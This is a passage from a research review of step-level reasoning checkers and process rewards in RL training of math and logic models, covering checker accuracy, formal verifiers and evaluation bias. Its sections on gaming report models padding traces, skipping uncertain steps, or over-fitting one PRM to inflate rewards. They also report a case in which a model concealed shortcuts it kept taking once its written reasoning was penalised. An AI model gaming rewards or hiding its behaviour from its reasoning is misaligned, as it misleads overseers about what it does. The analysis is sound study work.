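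The sharpest conflict over training is between two studies that started from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the starting model cannot explain it. Ye and colleagues' judge found flawed reasoning in 26% of correct answers before training and 8% after GRPO, while Ding and colleagues saw no decline. The studies used different judges and different problems. Ding and colleagues trained on DAPO-Math, on which models often fail every attempt, while Ye and colleagues measured the 8% on test problems that may have been easier than those behind the 26%. Either difference could explain the conflict, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

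In other experiments, the starting model clearly matters. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, tasks with high CIR and SR before training tended to have high values afterwards, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.62, and a handful of expert traces changed the outcome. Similarly, in the maze experiments, answer-only training slightly raised validity in one model and roughly halved it in another. An outcome reward mostly reinforces how the model already works. Training on answers can therefore improve traces that the model already uses and that are mostly valid, but it does not discourage a shortcut that already produces correct answers.

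## When the step checker is wrong or can be gamed

A model can reach correct answers through shortcuts, and a step checker can discourage only the shortcuts it recognises. The checker's mistakes also weaken the training signal, and the model can learn to exploit the ones that increase its reward.

### How accurate the checkers are

Precision and recall measure how well a checker detects flawed positives. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are flawed, and recall is the share of flawed traces that the checker flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only if both are high.

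Ding and colleagues measured all three on the solutions in ProcessBench that reach the correct answer, some of which contain errors. The table gives percentages for six of the checkers they tested.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 50.0 | 66.2 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 76.6 | 83.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3 | 91.0 | 81.8 |
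| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | 69.4 | 97.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 85.1 | 90.8 | 87.8 |
| FAPO's trained 4B checker | 87.5 | 91.4 | 89.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct finds almost every flawed trace, but it is too critical. The researchers found that checkers like this often flag trivial issues, such as a fraction left unsimplified. They trained their own checker from the same model, using reinforcement learning on about 85,000 solutions in which Qwen3-32B had marked the first error. This raised precision by 18 points and lowered recall by 6.5 points.

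The trained checker did slightly better than its teacher, Qwen3-32B, possibly because the researchers trained it only on the teacher's consistent verdicts. This filtering cannot remove a mistake the teacher makes every time. The checker's extra accuracy also improved the models trained with it, which outperformed models trained with the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the checker.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 traces with correct answers, 300 of them flawed. FAPO's checker catches 91.4% of the flawed traces, or 274. If 87.5% of the traces it flags are flawed, it flags 313 and so also rejects 39 valid ones. The table gives the same calculation for four checkers.

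| Checker | Valid traces lost, of 700 | Flawed traces kept, of 300 | Flawed share of remaining traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 199 | 101 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 77 | 50 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 129 | 6 | 1% |
| FAPO's trained checker | 39 | 26 | 4% |

The best checker depends on the training design. A developer who filters a large dataset might prefer Qwen3-4B-Instruct, because it leaves the cleanest data and more traces can replace the lost ones. Under a hard gate, the same checker would deny the reward to 129 valid traces, so FAPO's checker would be better.

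Even a poor checker reduces the incentive to guess. Suppose a checker has recall c and rejects a share f of valid traces. If valid traces always reach the correct answer, the expected reward under a hard gate is

α(1 − f) + (1 − α)ε(1 − c)

As before, α is the share of valid traces and ε is the chance that an invalid one succeeds. With α at 0.5, increasing ε from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.1 to the expected outcome reward. The same increase adds only 0.034 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the checker and 0.009 with FAPO's checker. But these two smaller figures hold only if the checker's recall stays the same whatever the model does. If one kind of flawed trace always passes, the model can produce more of that kind, which lowers recall.

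### Why the scores vary between tests

The 1,000-trace example also assumes that each checker's precision on the test set stays the same in a mix with 30% flawed traces. If half the test traces were flawed, FAPO's checker, with its precision of 87.5%, would have rejected 13% of the valid ones. At that rate, it would reject 91 valid traces in the example instead of 39.

Mang and colleagues compared Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdicts with those of human annotators on 859 correct answers. They report a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 83.2% for identifying valid traces. For identifying flawed traces, their published counts give a precision of 76% and a recall of 97%, so the annotators accepted about a quarter of the traces that Gemini rejected. That fraction depends on the mix of valid and flawed traces in the sample.

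| Benchmark | Flawed according to people | Valid traces Gemini rejected | Gemini's recall | Gemini's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 14% | 18% | 100% | 47% |
| AIME2024 | 41% | 19% | 97% | 78% |
| AMC2023 | 45% | 13% | 98% | 86% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 16% | 95% | 87% |

Gemini rejected a similar share of valid traces on all four benchmarks. Its precision was much lower on MATH500 because few traces there were flawed, so mistaken rejections made up a larger share of all its rejections.

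Successful training has the same effect. In the 1,000-trace example, FAPO's checker rejects 5.6% of valid traces. If training reduces the number of flawed traces from 300 to 100 and the checker's error rates don't change, its precision falls from 87.5% to about 64%. A checker that is good enough at the start of training may therefore penalise many valid traces by the end.

Mang and colleagues also compared three checkers that need less compute. A PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, scored an F1 of 0.38, a prompted Qwen3-4B scored 0.55, and their own model, which grades solutions against marking schemes, scored 0.69. Ding and colleagues found a score of 0.80 for a different PRM of the same size, but they tested it on traces from different models and used a different standard. Mang and colleagues don't count errors that a trace later corrects.

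F1 also depends on the share of flawed traces in the test. A useless checker that flags every trace has perfect recall, and its precision equals that share. If 38% of the traces are flawed, as the annotators found for the outcome-trained model, this checker scores 0.55. An F1 score therefore means little unless the share is also known. The scores for the PRM and the rubric model are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cutoff that gave each one its best result.

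A PRM seems to be least reliable on hard problems, where a model most needs guidance. Agrawal and colleagues multiplied a PRM's step scores to get one score per trace and compared it with whether the answer was correct. The two agreed reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less on OlympiadBench and DAPO-Math, where many traces with correct answers got low scores. Some of those traces may have deserved low scores because their reasoning was flawed.

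A marking scheme makes the checker's task easier. When people reviewed 1,320 of Gemini's marks against the schemes, they found 12 too high, 7 too low and the rest accurate. Without a scheme, Gemini agreed with people on only 88% of traces about whether the reasoning was sound. But even a checker that follows its scheme accurately can miss flaws. Of the traces to which the smaller rubric model gave full marks, 17.6% were flawed. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of the schemes from the benefit of using Gemini to write them.

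### Programs and proof checkers

A program can give an exact result for whatever it tests. The scripts that replayed the maze logs and checked the iGSM word problems were reliable because those tasks have fixed rules. Before a program can check ordinary reasoning, a language model has to translate the text into a formal language, and it can make mistakes in the translation.

Feng and colleagues' VeriCoT illustrates the trade-off. It combines a solver with a language model that supplies missing premises. The table shows the share of traces that pass with and without these premises. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows the share of correct-answer traces that fail.

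| Dataset | Pass with added premises | Pass without them | Correct-answer traces that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic) | 45.2% | 3.3% | 44% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 2.9% | 74% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 0.6% | 83% |

If VeriCoT were used as a hard gate, it would cancel the reward for most correct answers on two of the three datasets. Some of the reasoning traces behind those answers do contain invalid steps, but the researchers did not measure how many. The "precision" they report is the share of passing traces that have correct answers, so it cannot be compared with the figures for learned checkers.

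Few traces pass without the added premises, so the result depends heavily on the inexact part of the system. A language model that reviewed the premises found 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones acceptable, depending on the dataset. It judged that the source text supported 87% to 96% of the premises VeriCoT had attributed to that text. The solver proves only that the formal version of the argument follows from the formal premises, so a mistranslated step or an unfounded premise can let a bad trace through, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

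Their experiment with revision also suggests that a formal check can become less informative when a model revises its traces to pass it. They told a model why its traces had failed and asked it to rewrite them. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%, and the share of passing traces with correct answers fell from 94.1% to 90.1%. That share also fell slightly on the tax questions but rose on BioASQ, so the evidence is mixed.

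Chen and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in VeriLogic, which uses the proof checker Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the formal premises, but those premises may misrepresent the original problem. A statement may also be provable even if Lean rejects a proof of it, so a failed proof and a failed disproof don't show that the facts leave the question open. VeriLogic has no formal check for answers that the question is open. When the answer is that the statement is true or false, it doesn't check every sentence of the reasoning.

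Lean accepted only 42.3% of the proofs at first, and 76.4% after several rounds of repair using its error messages. For training and testing, the researchers kept only problems that they could translate into Lean, and they also required an accepted proof for a true or false answer. The results therefore provide little evidence about problems that are hard to translate.

Even an exact step checker can harm training if its rewards go to the wrong part of the trace. VeriLogic rewards the argument for a statement and the argument against it separately. When Chen and colleagues swapped these two rewards, average accuracy fell from 93.7% to 72.8%, well below the 92.7% of plain GRPO. Applying every local reward to the whole response gave 90.8%, which was also worse than plain GRPO.

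### How models have gamed step rewards

Ye and colleagues saw the model game a PRM when they added the PRM's average step score to the outcome reward. Responses kept getting longer, filled with wordy, repetitive steps, and quickly lost variety. This helps explain why accuracy fell below that of plain GRPO.

Averaging step scores rewards padding. Suppose the steps of a short solution score 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.90, for an average of 0.79. If the model adds six harmless restatements that score 0.99 each, the average rises to 0.91, even though the doubtful third step remains. When every answer in a group is correct, the traces' rewards differ only in their PRM scores. GRPO normalizes rewards within the group, so even a small PRM bonus can create a strong incentive to pad.

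Ding and colleagues found almost the opposite behaviour with a different rule, which rewarded the proportion of steps before the first detected error. A ten-step trace with its first error in the eighth step scores 70%, while a trace that gives five safe steps and then jumps to the answer can score 100% if the checker doesn't flag the gap. The model learned to write only the steps it was very confident about and leave out the rest, which produced unexplained jumps that make a trace hard to trust. Accuracy rose faster at first than with an outcome reward, but then stalled.

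Agrawal and colleagues replaced the answer reward with the product of a PRM's step scores. No score is above 1, so padding a response with extra steps cannot raise the product. The PRM scores still rose quickly during training, while correctness stayed almost flat. In one example, a response about circles and squares has tidy, numbered steps and a high PRM score, but a basic reasoning error leads to the wrong answer.

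Correctness alone is weak evidence of gaming here, because the test problems were so hard that hardly any method solved them. A second PRM that was not used in training gives better evidence.

| Training method | Score from the PRM used in training | Score from the second PRM | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of PRM scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

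The two PRMs rank the methods in opposite orders. The model trained on the product apparently learned what one PRM scores highly, and little of that carried over to the other.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that VeriGate's advantages do not change if a trick shifts or rescales the summed step scores by the same amount for every trace in a group. This protects against gaming only once every trace in the group uses the trick. A new trick appears in only some of the traces at first, and those traces score above the others, so training reinforces it.

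It is harder to tell whether a model has gamed a marking scheme. Training with Mang and colleagues' graded reward made solutions longer, which could mean fuller arguments or padding. They argue that the extra length wasn't padding, because longer solutions were less likely to be correct and sound, with a correlation of −0.24. But harder problems tend to produce both longer solutions and more errors, so the correlation would probably be negative whether or not the model was padding. A better test would compare solutions of different lengths to the same problem.

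### Why filtering is safer but not immune

Ye and colleagues designed PROF to avoid this problem by using PRM scores only to choose which traces to train on. A wrong answer cannot earn a positive reward, however good its steps look. Once a correct trace scores high enough to stay in the group, a higher score adds no reward. PROF also penalizes very long traces, which directly limits padding. In their runs, response length stayed under control and the outputs lost variety only gradually.

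The method also worked with a weaker checker. Replacing the seven-billion-parameter PRM with one of 1.5 billion parameters lowered PROF-BOTH's average accuracy from 51.7% to 50.5%, still above GRPO's 49.9%. With either PRM, adding the scores to the reward gave lower accuracy than GRPO.

Filtering still favours whatever the PRM scores highly. Suppose that 1% of correct traces use a trick that always puts them at the top of the ranking. Dropping the lower half of the traces raises that share to 2%. If the model reproduces the remaining mix exactly each time, the share doubles every round and reaches 64% after six. Real training is less regular, but a small bias in the PRM can still grow over many rounds because PROF filters throughout training. A developer who filters a dataset this way only once, before fine-tuning, can at most double the share.

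The strength of the filter matters for the same reason. Keeping one trace in four can quadruple the share of a favoured style in a single round. This may partly explain why PROF's accuracy eventually fell when the researchers sampled more traces but kept the same number.

### When training changes only what the model writes

In all these cases, a reader could see the effects of gaming in the trace. Training can also hide a behaviour without removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

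This penalty applied when a model mentioned a shortcut, so the easiest way to avoid it was to stay silent about the shortcut. A validity check instead penalizes steps that do not follow, so a model can avoid the penalty by reasoning better.

A model can also satisfy the step checker by writing a better justification for an answer it reached in another way. A model penalised for cancelling the 6s in 16/64 might learn to divide the top and bottom by 16, or it might learn to recall 1/4 and write out the division afterwards. Both produce the same text, so the checker cannot distinguish them.

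Whether a trace needs to be faithful depends on what it is for. A valid proof holds, and a student can learn from a valid derivation, however the model found the answer. But someone who reads traces to find out what a model is doing needs them to be faithful. The Argon case shows that pressure on the written reasoning can make the text look better while the behaviour it conceals continues. That is a problem with faithfulness, so it is not direct evidence against validity checks. The main experiments with FAPO, PROF and graded rewards measured whether traces were sound or useful. They did not test faithfulness by altering individual steps to see whether the model's answers depended on them.

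### When similar models filter and grade

Researchers often use related models to check reasoning traces during training and to judge the results, and these models may miss the same flaws. Suppose 30 of 100 correct answers have flawed reasoning, but the checker and the judge can detect only the same 20 cases. If training reduces the detectable cases from 20 to 5 while the undetectable ones rise from 10 to 15, the judge's count would fall by three-quarters, but the true number would fall by only a third, from 30 to 20.

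FAPO is exposed to this problem because the trained model, the checker, the model that labelled the checker's training data and the final judge all belong to the Qwen family. Its test of the checker is less circular than its test of the trained model because it uses ProcessBench, which human experts labelled. The graded-reward experiment has the same weakness as FAPO, since Gemini gave both the training marks and the final verdicts. Ye and colleagues used a PRM from the Qwen family and a Claude model as the judge, which makes shared blind spots less likely. They also found the smallest improvement, with the flawed share falling from 8% to 6%, but the methods differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the judge.

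Human audits can reveal such a bias if they are large enough. Ding and colleagues examined only 60 correct answers from each model. By a standard power calculation, they would have needed about 250 from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they found.

In Mang and colleagues' audit, Gemini wrongly rejected 16% of the valid traces from the outcome-trained model and 17% of those from the model trained on Gemini's grades. It missed 8 of 152 flawed traces from the first model and 1 of 153 from the second. These error rates give no sign that Gemini favoured the model trained on its grades.

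The method's large reported gains look smaller in the same audit. Gemini found flaws in 46% of the outcome-trained model's correct answers and 45% of the other model's, an even smaller difference than the five points the annotators found.

People are not a perfect standard either. Uesato and colleagues' two raters often disagreed about whether a solution to a school word problem contained an error. Mang and colleagues' annotators could consult search engines and language models, so their judgements were not entirely independent of the models'. They also left out four problems that were too hard for them or whose solutions they were unsure they understood. As models solve harder problems, more of their traces will be too difficult for human annotators to judge, and it will be harder to find out whether a checker is right.
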